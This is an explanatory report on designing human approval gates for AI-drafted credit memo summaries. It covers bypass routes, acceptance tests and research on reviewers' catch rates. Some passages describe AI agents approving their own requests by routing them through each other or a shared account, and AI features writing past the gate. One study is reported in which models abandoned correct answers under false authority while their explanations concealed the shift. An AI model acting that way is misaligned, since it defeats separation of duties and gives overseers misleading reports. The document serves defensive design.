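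They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in three public collections, covering code review, translation and writing assistance. The original text was available for 252,386 of these decisions, and the rebuilt record reproduced its hash every time. No experiment has been run on a live system, so nobody knows whether the design stops more bypasses than the approval tools companies already have.

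The same data support the strict rule on reuse. In the translation records, exact-match reuse would have skipped 16.8 percent of reviews. The reused decision differed from the human's in about a third of those, or 5.3 percent of all cases. An automatic rule for short, low-risk passages did worse, and humans decided differently in about 63 percent of the extra reviews it skipped. The human decisions weren't necessarily better, since translators may simply vary in their wording. In code review, decisions differed in only about 1 percent of skipped reviews, but there were few exact matches to reuse. Loan files would probably have few as well, because accounts change and loans are amended.

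The design also assumes one decision-maker per gate. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approval by several people as an open problem.

### What maker-checker adds

A relationship manager who approved their own summary could meet all four conditions if the policy listed them as a qualified reviewer. Maker-checker prevents this by requiring the preparer and the approver to be different people. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents AI agents may use, similarly requires that whoever publishes a version isn't its author. It enforces this rule in the service that changes a document's status. If a bank only hid the "Approve" button from the preparer, someone could still send the same command by another route.

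AI agents can bypass the rule unless the bank identifies the people using them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a warning from an earlier analysis that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. More simply, a relationship manager at any bank could accept a summary they requested themselves if the agent runs under a shared account, such as "credit-operations", and the system records that account as the preparer instead of the manager. The record therefore has to name the person who made the request, and only people should have permission to accept summaries.

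The two designs conflict over edits by the reviewer. Under guarded commits, a reviewer can edit a summary and approve the result in one step. Under the ContextNest rule, the reviewer becomes the author of the new version and can't approve it. The stricter rule suits a credit memo better, because reviewers also make mistakes when they replace a figure. To save time, a bank could let the original reviewer approve changes to spelling and layout. Any other edit would go to a second person, who would inspect the changed claims and everything that depends on them. Changes of wording also need a second person, because the only false word in the manufacturer's summary was "recurring".

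### The manufacturer's summary, from draft to memo

The relationship manager asks for a summary of the manufacturer's accounts. The model drafts version 1, with EBITDA of $6.0 million and a DSCR of 1.50. The checks leave one question open, about the large amount of other operating income. The workflow service sends the summary to Okafor, an invented senior credit officer.

Okafor finds the note about the insurance payment and removes the payment from EBITDA, which lowers the DSCR to 1.20. Her edit creates version 2. The checks run again and report a breach of credit policy. Because Okafor wrote the new figures, the service assigns version 2 to another senior credit officer, Weiss. He compares it with the accounts and accepts it. The ledger now holds an approval for the hash of version 2.

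Before release, the relationship manager learns that the borrower spent 0.5 million clearing the warehouse site. He adds this one-off cost back, which raises EBITDA to 5.3 million and the DSCR to 1.325. His edit creates version 3, and Weiss's approval lapses. If he had changed the stored text without notifying the workflow service, the release service would still have blocked it, because the hashes would differ. The gate does not check whether his adjustment is correct, though in this case it may well be. Weiss asks for the contractor's invoices, adds them to the file and accepts version 3.

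Programmers work under a similar rule. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes an option that dismisses out-of-date approvals and requires new ones. The Open Source Security Foundation warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that without such a rule, a developer can get approval for one piece of code and then submit another.

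The next day, the manufacturer's accountant sends corrected accounts that move 0.2 million of profit into the following year. Version 3 is unchanged and its hash still matches, but the approval record lists the old accounts, so the workflow service returns the summary to "drafted". Version 4 gives EBITDA of 5.1 million and a DSCR of 1.275. Okafor inspects and accepts it, and the release service writes it to the memo.

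The release service has to take the approval and the source list from the same record. Suppose Okafor had accepted version 4 and then withdrawn her approval, but the system had never cancelled the approval of version 3. A check that accepted any live approval and any up-to-date source list could pair the approval of version 3 with the source list for version 4. Both would be genuine, but no live approval would cover the new accounts. Santos-Grueiro identifies this as a general weakness of systems that check each fact separately.

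A bank also has to decide which new documents void an approval. If every email did, few summaries would stay approved long enough to reach a memo. A workable rule is that new financial statements, amendments and guarantees void an approval automatically, while the reviewer decides about anything else. The rule depends on correct filing, so an amendment that someone saves as "correspondence" could fail to void the approval.

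If corrected accounts arrive after release but before the committee meets, the release service can't withdraw the summary. The bank should compare the sources again when the committee opens the memo and put a warning at the top if anything has changed.

### Ways around the gate

The manufacturer's summary needed four versions and three acceptances, and a banker with a deadline might look for a way around the gate. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* repeats an old principle of computer security, that a checkpoint works only if every request passes through it. A summary can usually get into a credit memo by several routes that bypass the gate.

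The most obvious way around the gate is to paste a paragraph from a chatbot, or from a rejected draft, into the memo. The memo editor can block new text that matches any stored, unreleased draft, but this won't catch a paraphrase or text from a tool whose drafts the bank doesn't store. A stronger remedy is to require a link to a released claim or a source page for every figure in the memo, whether a banker or a model produced it. This creates extra work on figures that bankers found themselves, and it doesn't cover claims without figures, such as "management has a strong record."

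Free-text fields encourage the same behaviour. A template may protect the section on repayment capacity but leave an open box for "other comments". The bank can reserve the factual sections for the release service, keep one labelled box for the banker's opinion and scan that box for numbers, dates and covenant terms. A sentence such as "earnings comfortably cover debt service" would still pass the scan. Removing the box would be worse, because the committee needs the banker's argument.

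Spreadsheets are harder to control because their contents can change after release. If the memo's DSCR table is linked to a workbook, a new number in the workbook can appear in the memo without anyone editing the memo. The release service should copy fixed values instead of live links, and the bank should treat any cell filled in by an AI feature as part of an AI summary. The service should hash the values and formulas that feed the memo rather than the whole file, since saving a workbook can change its bytes even when its contents stay the same. These controls don't prevent someone from reading a number in an uninspected workbook and typing it into the memo.

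Vendors can also add AI features to software the bank already uses. An update to the spreading software, for example, might start filling empty fields with a model's estimates. The bank can require notice in the contract, have new features switched off by default and rerun its tests after each update. But notice may come late, and the memo system can't distinguish a feature running under the banker's own account from the banker typing. Removing bankers' direct write permission in the factual sections prevents such a feature from bypassing the gate, although bankers must then use the gate even for small corrections.

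Even a memo made entirely of released summaries can contradict itself. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a software release that passed every automated check, although the final report gave a score of 100 when the underlying record supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. This is one developer's account of his own systems, but a credit memo could easily have the same problem if its cover page still shows the manufacturer's DSCR as 1.50 after the body has changed to 1.275. Software should compare repeated figures across the finished memo before it goes to the committee.

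### Few public workflows include a human step

It is hard to measure how often people build gates inside banks, but a public library of workflows offers some evidence. n8n is a tool for connecting software services by drawing a diagram, and its users share their workflows as templates. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 templates that include a language model. It followed the diagram for up to six steps from each model to see whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or writing to a database.

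| What lies between the model and the action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Only software logic, such as a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The output reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The researchers could not trace the model's path | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an outside action, 3.9 percent had a human step. Many of these workflows are probably demonstration templates, and most don't need approval as much as a loan does. Private workflows, including those of banks, may look very different. The researchers read workflow diagrams without watching the workflows run, and they counted a human step only if its type or wording made the approval explicit.

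Even the 167 workflows in the human group may not all be gated. Tang and colleagues put a workflow in that group if any of its paths to an action included a person, so some may have a second path without one. That second path matters most to a bank, because an uninspected summary could reach a credit memo through it.

One template in the study is a reasonable model for a small gate. It sends AI-written content to a person through Slack or email. If the person approves the content, the template publishes it. If they reject it, it goes to a separate step, and if they don't respond, the question goes to a manager. Another template, for tracking invoices, involves a person only when the software flags a case as ambiguous, which isn't enough for a gate.

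### Acceptance tests

Before using the gate, the bank should try to get bad summaries through it. It can do this with an invented borrower in a copy of the live system, and repeat the test after every change to the memo software, the model or the permissions.

| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Write to the memo from the drafting service's account, then from a banker's account | Both fail. |
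| Press "Approve" while the ledger is offline | The summary stays in review. |
| Change one digit after acceptance | Release fails and the approval lapses. |
| Add newer accounts to the file after acceptance | The summary returns to "drafted". |
| Raise the DSCR floor after acceptance | Release fails until someone reviews the summary under the new policy. |
| Approve a summary as its preparer, directly and through an agent | Both fail. |
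| Have an analyst approve a 12 million dollar loan's summary | Release fails. |
| Attach one summary's approval record to another | Release fails. |
| Leave a summary unanswered past its time limit | It goes to the reviewer's manager and stays out of the memo. |
| Cut the connection during release, then retry | The memo contains the summary once, with one matching record. |
| Paste a rejected paragraph into the comments box | The editor blocks it. |
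| Release a properly accepted summary | The exact text appears in the memo. |

The last test matters because the bank will soon start making exceptions to a gate that blocks good summaries. Failing any of the other tests should delay the launch, since a single open route can let through any number of uninspected summaries. The bank should also have someone outside the project look for routes the table doesn't list.

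A gate that passes all these tests proves that a particular person with the right authority approved this version of the summary, but not that the person read it. If Weiss had accepted version 2 after ten seconds without opening the accounts, the hashes would still have matched and the ledger would have held a valid approval.

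## How often human reviewers catch errors

The gate's value depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected every claim would catch every error. Most of the evidence on both rates comes from outside credit departments, and some of it applies to credit review better than the rest.

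### Checking figures from company reports

The experiment most like checking a claim against its source is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, scope 2 the electricity it buys and scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements, so they knew which ones were wrong, and they modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work.

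| Error in the statement | Share caught | Similar error in a credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% | EBITDA of 4.8 million appears as 8.4 million. |
| The right table but the wrong year or scope | About 77% | The summary gives last year's EBITDA as this year's. |
| A figure that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | An insurance payment counts towards recurring earnings. |

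Workers could catch the first two kinds of error just by finding the right cell. The third kind required them to apply rules printed at the bottom of every screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. More than two thirds of the workers still accepted the wrong figure.

Lack of knowledge also produced false alarms. One statement in a BlackBerry table was correct, but confirming it required knowing that there are two accepted ways to calculate scope 2 emissions. Only 21 percent of the workers judged it correct.

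Overall accuracy was between 66 and 68 percent, only about 10 points better than rejecting everything without looking. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those had wrong statements, so a worker who rejected all seven would have scored 57 percent.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a statement. These workers rejected fewer statements, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison and no different in a fuller statistical model. The abstract mentions only the increase in missed errors. That increase probably matters more to a bank than the drop in false alarms, because a needless query takes a few minutes, while a missed error can put a bad loan on the books.

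Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half of the workers could earn 0.75 pounds on top of the 1.95 pounds for the task if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The workers may also have been trying already but not known enough, which would fit the results on the reporting rules.

Attitudes to AI were linked to reviewers' accuracy. Of the final group, 1,230 had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week before the task. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the study doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate. With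 a different mix of right and wrong statements, the sceptics' false alarms might also have outweighed the extra errors they caught.

The workers spent about as long on wrong statements (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Time spent had almost no raw correlation with accuracy, although slower workers were somewhat more accurate in the model that accounted for other differences. A bank can reasonably distrust a ten-second approval of a full summary, but it can't assume that a long review was a good one.

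The study is too pessimistic about credit review in some ways and too optimistic in others. A credit officer should know the rules much better than a worker paid two pounds, and has more to lose. But the workers had the right table in front of them, while a credit officer may have to find it in a 120-page report. None of the errors was an omission. Most of the scored statements were wrong, whereas Luo and colleagues' program refuted fewer than 2 percent of the claims in AI investment memos. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions impaired the workers' judgement. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI recommendation meant extra paperwork, but they have no data on it.

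### Bankers who had been warned

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented in 2024. About half worked in banking and half in human resources. Each banker saw 12 pairs of loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game in which they received money, saw it triple and decided how much to return. The banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen applicants had returned.

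About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and contrast it with automation bias.

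Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among those advised by the fair AI, while those advised by the generic AI tended to favour men. Professionals can therefore override a system often and still take on its bias. Most participants would also have earned more by following either AI, so many of their overrides made the result worse.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The participants were much more like credit officers than Beck's were, but their task was less like checking an AI summary. They chose between people and had no document to open or error to find, so the experiment doesn't give a catch rate. It does give a bank reason to doubt that a general warning, such as "this model sometimes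 misreads covenants", will lead reviewers to question the right summaries. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

Doctors now review a lot of text written by language models. Like credit officers, they have expertise, little time and responsibility for the result. In 2025, Biro and co-authors tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages in a simulation, and four of the AI drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors dealt with the errors inadequately, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25 to 35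 percent. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

These are poor results for experts, and the errors weren't rare, since more than a fifth of the drafts had one. But the sample is small, and a doctor skimming a short reply isn't required to check each claim against the source. The study is better evidence of what happens when a busy expert reads a plausible draft than of what a proper inspection would find.

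Human review works well elsewhere in medicine. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. These errors were probably easier to catch than those in the drafted replies because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a fluent but wrong statement doesn't stand out. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A reviewer would therefore find it hard to notice if the summary left out the packaging manufacturer's dependence on one customer.

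Reviewers' own reports are a poor substitute for an experiment. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their notes, 44 percent said they find errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. Another 41 percent said they correct nearly all of it, and 16 percent said they correct a tenth or less. A doctor who corrects very little may have an accurate tool or may be missing its errors, and the survey results don't show which. A bank that counts only its reviewers' corrections has the same problem.

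### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

The best-known measurement of automation bias among specialists is an experiment that Dratsch and co-authors published in 2023. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises it. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating in 79.7 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

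The gap between the two conditions somewhat overstates the harm from bad suggestions, because it also includes any help from correct ones. But even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

Older research on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, suggests that skilled readers can do worse with the software's help. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which it raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 0.016 for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 0.145 for the six most discriminating. An average over all the readers would have hidden most of this difference. A bank's competence test for reviewers should therefore include work with an AI summary on the screen, because a reviewer who does well alone may do worse with one.

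In an experiment by Gaube and co-authors, also described by Roy and colleagues, clinicians received advice that humans had written, though some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount whatever the label. A heading that reads "AI-generated, please verify" may therefore do little by itself to help reviewers catch errors.

A credit officer can usually check a figure such as debt service against the source page, whereas a radiologist has to interpret an image. Wrong suggestions about such figures should therefore do less harm than they did in the mammography experiment, provided that the officer opens the page. Checking a claim like "earnings comfortably cover debt service" is closer to the radiologists' task because it requires interpretation.

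Researchers divide the errors that automation causes into commission errors, in which a person abandons a correct judgement because of a wrong cue, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system didn't flag it. Dratsch measured responses to wrong cues. In the manufacturer's case, an omission error is more likely, because nothing in the summary directs the reviewer to the note on page 88 about the insurance payment.

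### Why a better model can lower the catch rate

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", so they stopped looking sooner and needed stronger evidence before saying "yes".

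Critics suspected that laboratory conditions had exaggerated the effect. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect vanished, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But the effect also appears among professionals doing ordinary work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added known cancers to the normal workload of a breast screening service over several months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of them, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Hasty key presses can't explain this difference, because the radiologists weren't pressing keys at speed.

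No one seems to have run this experiment with claims in financial documents. The effect could be weaker there, because a reviewer comparing 50 claims with their sources has a list to complete, while someone scanning an image decides when to stop. It is likely to be strongest where the reviewer also decides when to stop, such as when reading the notes for anything the summary left out.

Trust in a tool can also affect review before the reviewer starts looking for errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five.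 Participants sensibly relied more on the tool when they had seen it fail less.

The bids moved less than the failures did, though. If bidders had cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to do as well for them, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may also have doubted their own ability to write the tool's instructions. Anthis and colleagues measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they caught its errors. Beck and colleagues came closer to testing error detection. They made the first three statements either all right or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how well people judged the next seven. So a short run of good or bad results may not change a reviewer's habits, but neither study covers the months of mostly correct summaries that a credit officer would see.

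A reviewer might also check less for reasons that have nothing to do with inattention. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, a theoretical paper about academic publishing, models a reader who can trust a paper or pay a cost to verify it. If the paper is right with probability ρ, a wrong result does damage D, and verification costs c and catches a share η of the errors, verifying is better than trusting when

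(1 − ρ) × η × D ≥ c

To use invented numbers for credit review, suppose that inspecting a summary costs 200 dollars of effort and catches half of the errors, and that a material error that escapes costs the bank 20,000 dollars on average. Inspection is then worthwhile for the bank if at least 2 percent of summaries contain such an error. If an escaped error costs the reviewer only the equivalent of 2,000 dollars in blame and lost pay, inspection is worthwhile for the reviewer only if at least 20 percent of summaries contain one. At an error rate of 30 percent, careful inspection is worthwhile for both. If a better model lowers the rate to 5 percent, inspection is still worthwhile for the bank, but not for a reviewer who considers only personal costs.

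The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Suppose an old model makes eight errors that a reviewer can find by looking up a cell and two that require applying a rule. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught 77 percent of the first kind and 31 percent of the second, which would give an overall catch rate of 68 percent. If a new model makes only two errors of each kind, the catch rate falls to 54 percent, even though the reviewer works as before. This shift seems to have begun, since Zhu and colleagues found that recent models seldom miscopied a number but often picked one that belonged to something else.

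Reviewers' lower catch rate when errors are rare is not a reason to keep a worse model, since fewer errors may still get through overall. In Wolfe's luggage experiment, participants would have missed 35 tools per thousand images when tools were common and only three when they were rare. The danger is that a bank measures its reviewers' catch rate with an old model and assumes that it still applies after an upgrade.

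### What a second reviewer adds

Banks often respond to a missed error by requiring another reviewer to sign off. If two reviewers each caught 60 percent of errors independently, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent and catch 84 percent. Independence is hard to achieve even between reviewers who never speak, because some errors are difficult for everyone. Two reviewers performing like Beck's workers would catch about 95 percent of errors that involve the wrong year or scope, but only 52 percent of those that require knowing the rules. A second reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge catches the largest share of the first reviewer's misses among the kinds of error the first already catches fairly well.

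Hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In 2020, Koyama and co-authors reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors or less harm than a single check. A later study by Westbrook and co-authors suggests a reason. Observers watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Nearly all of the mandatory double checks were not independent, because one nurse told the other what to expect, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for confirmation. These checks showed no clear benefit over single checks. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a medicine although no rule required it, perhaps because something had worried them.

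Checking a drug at the bedside takes a minute or two and little reading, so the numbers don't transfer to loan files. But the second person to check a loan file is probably also told the answer beforehand. A credit officer who opens a summary marked "DSCR 1.50, confirmed by J. Okafor" is in much the same position as a nurse who is told the dose before checking it.

Two failures of layered checking at Citigroup are well documented. In August 2020, the bank was the administrative agent for a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, mostly its own money, repaying the loan's principal years early.

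Three people had approved the transfer under what the bank called a six-eye procedure. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citigroup manager in Delaware gave the final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the first contractor had to enter an internal account in three fields of the payment software, but he filled in only the one called "principal". All three people believed this was enough. The bank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, a trial court sided with them in 2021, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

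The Financial Times reported the second error in February 2025. In April 2024, Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The employee who entered the payment missed the error, and so did a second employee assigned to check the payment before it went through. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

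Maker-checker was formally in place for both errors. Anyone who shared the misunderstanding about the software would have missed the Revlon error, so a fourth reviewer with the same training would quite possibly have approved it too. Spotting the 81 trillion dollar error required no special knowledge, since no customer has ever held that much money, but two people who handled the payment missed it. Someone looking at different information caught it. For a credit memo, a second reviewer who rebuilds the DSCR from the accounts is likely to add more than one who rereads the first reviewer's work.

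A visible approval can also weaken the second check when it comes from someone senior. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and co-authors (2022), in which expert academic referees had the full text of the same paper but saw different author information. When the paper listed only its prominent co-author, a Nobel laureate, 23 percent of the referees recommended rejection. When it listed no author, 48 percent did, and when it listed only a junior co-author, 65 percent did. A junior analyst who sees that a senior credit officer has accepted a summary may be at least as reluctant to reject it. The analyst may also assume that the officer has checked the summary, while the officer relies on the analyst to catch any remaining errors.

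### A second model as the second reviewer

Using another language model for the second check would avoid the problem of office hierarchy, but not that of shared errors. Kuhle reports that Kim and co-authors (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

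Suppose a bank has two models extract the manufacturer's EBITDA and flags any difference between their figures. If the models give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, the comparison would miss those errors. The rate for loan documents could be higher or lower than the rate on the leaderboard. Buying the second model from a different supplier may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent.

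Models have also missed planted errors when reviewing someone else's work. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) includes a test in which a model checked a table of facts that people had extracted from research documents. The researchers had put errors into the table. The model noticed one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text, but missed all seven entries with the wrong type of objective and all 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns. It even cited a page as the source for some of the wrong entries. This was one test with a model from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better. However, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark on finding errors in financial documents, concludes that competitive models still struggle with the task.

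Roy and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a model should not see the first reviewer's decision either. They had four Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding that contradicted the answer. Claude Opus 5 gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only one of the 13 when a software tool returned the same finding. The other three models deferred to the supposed radiologist more than 85 percent of the time.

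This was a pilot with 20 images, and the two kinds of message differed in format as well as in source, so the name "radiologist" may not be the only cause of the change. The explanations gave almost no sign of the change, which should worry a bank more. In one case, Opus 5 first described the patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then said the same image showed a loss of that curve, in agreement with the radiologist. A credit officer who read only the second explanation would think the model had confirmed the finding independently.

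### Does requiring human oversight deliver it?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can tell good outputs from bad ones and will intervene at the right moments. Green argued that the research contradicts this, because people often defer to wrong outputs, and when they do override an output, it is often a correct one.

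If so, the policies are harmful as well as ineffective. They let agencies justify adopting tools they would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable, since a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, front-line workers who had little chance of preventing it get the blame, instead of the people who chose or built the tool. Green proposed moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case.

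Green was writing about governments, and mostly about algorithms that predict or recommend, such as those that score a defendant's risk of reoffending, but his argument applies fairly well to banks. A bank might buy a weak summarising tool because it expects a reviewer to check everything, then blame the reviewer when an error gets through. The Joint Research Centre's results also support his argument, because professionals who had been warned were no better at resisting the biased system.

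His critics are right, however, that an overseer can look up the answer for most claims in an AI summary but not for predictions about people. Even Beck's untrained workers caught about three quarters of the errors that could be found just by checking the right cell. Human review of dictated medical notes removed most of the serious errors. In lending, the German research institute HIIG argues from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is weaker evidence than a measured improvement, but a rule for recurring earnings can't anticipate every insurance payment, so someone has to judge the cases it doesn't cover.

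Others accept much of Green's evidence and conclude that oversight needs better conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four requirements set out by Sterz and co-authors. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own work (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. These overlap with the OCC's list of expertise, information, authority and capacity, which has no counterpart to motivation. In the paper's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. It would be unfair to count failure under that time limit against human reviewers in general.

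Software can also help the reviewer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats invented content as unavoidable in AI summaries and describes a way to flag omissions and unsupported claims for the reader. Lawyers checking a deposition summary have much the same task as bankers checking a summary of the accounts, so similar software could help bankers too.

These objections don't undermine Green's demand for evidence. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine similarly called for mandatory tests of human oversight. Its example was the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its driver to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. A human was formally in charge, but a test would have shown that no human could respond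 in that time.

Testing is difficult where people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and that matters such as fair hiring may have no agreed standard. The paper argues that expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now. Most credit claims are easier to test, because a bank can plant a wrong debt service figure in a summary and see whether the reviewer finds it. Before testing less clear-cut items, such as the cost of clearing the warehouse site, the bank would have to decide how an expert should treat them.

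### The missing figure

No published study appears to give a catch rate for credit officers checking AI summaries against borrower documents. Research on errors in finance has mostly counted the errors people or models make. For example, the August 2026 benchmark cites a Gartner survey in which 18 percent of finance practitioners made errors, but that figure doesn't show how many errors their reviewers found.

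In the closest studies, catch rates range from roughly 25 to 35 percent for doctors reading AI drafts to about 80 percent for online workers comparing simple figures with a table. The rates assumed earlier in the staffing example, 30 percent after one hour of inspection and 80 percent after four, fall in about the same range, but the studies don't validate them because none measured catch rates over hours of work on a loan file. Until someone runs such a study, a bank should plan separately for different kinds of error. It can reasonably expect its reviewers to find most misquoted figures when the source page is open beside the claim, but it has no good evidence that they will find an omission or a one-off gain described as recurring.

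## Designing the reviewer's task

If a bank can't count on its reviewers to notice an omission or a mislabelled gain, it has to ask them to look for one. A reviewer told only to "review this summary" could comply by reading it, finding it sensible and pressing "Accept". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Task design mostly affects detectability, because it determines which pages the reviewer opens and what they have to write down.

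### The inspection, step by step

1. Fill in a worksheet. Before the summary appears on the screen, the reviewer calculates EBITDA, debt service and the DSCR from the borrower's documents.
2. List the claims. Software splits the summary into claims and puts those that could be material at the top. The reviewer adds any that it missed.
3. Open each source. The screen shows the cited page beside the claim, and the reviewer reads the column headings and the whole clause or note.
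4. Record a result for each claim, with a page number. The options are "supported", "contradicted", "not supported by the cited page" and "unresolved".
5. Look for omissions. The reviewer goes through the notes, amendments and guarantees for facts that the committee would need and the summary leaves out.
6. Accept, edit, reject or escalate.

In the lighter tiers, the reviewer follows the same steps for fewer claims and documents.

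The reviewer can accept a summary if the documents support every claim the tier covers and nothing material is missing. The reviewer can edit an error that is correctable from the file, but a second person then has to inspect the change. If the model used the wrong year's accounts, or the corrections would amount to a rewrite, the reviewer should reject the summary. The reviewer should escalate questions they can't settle, such as whether the loan agreement's definition of EBITDA allows a particular add-back. The summary stays in review while a lawyer or a more senior credit officer answers. The screen shouldn't offer "Accept" while any material claim is unresolved, because a reviewer with a deadline may otherwise assume the claim is probably fine.

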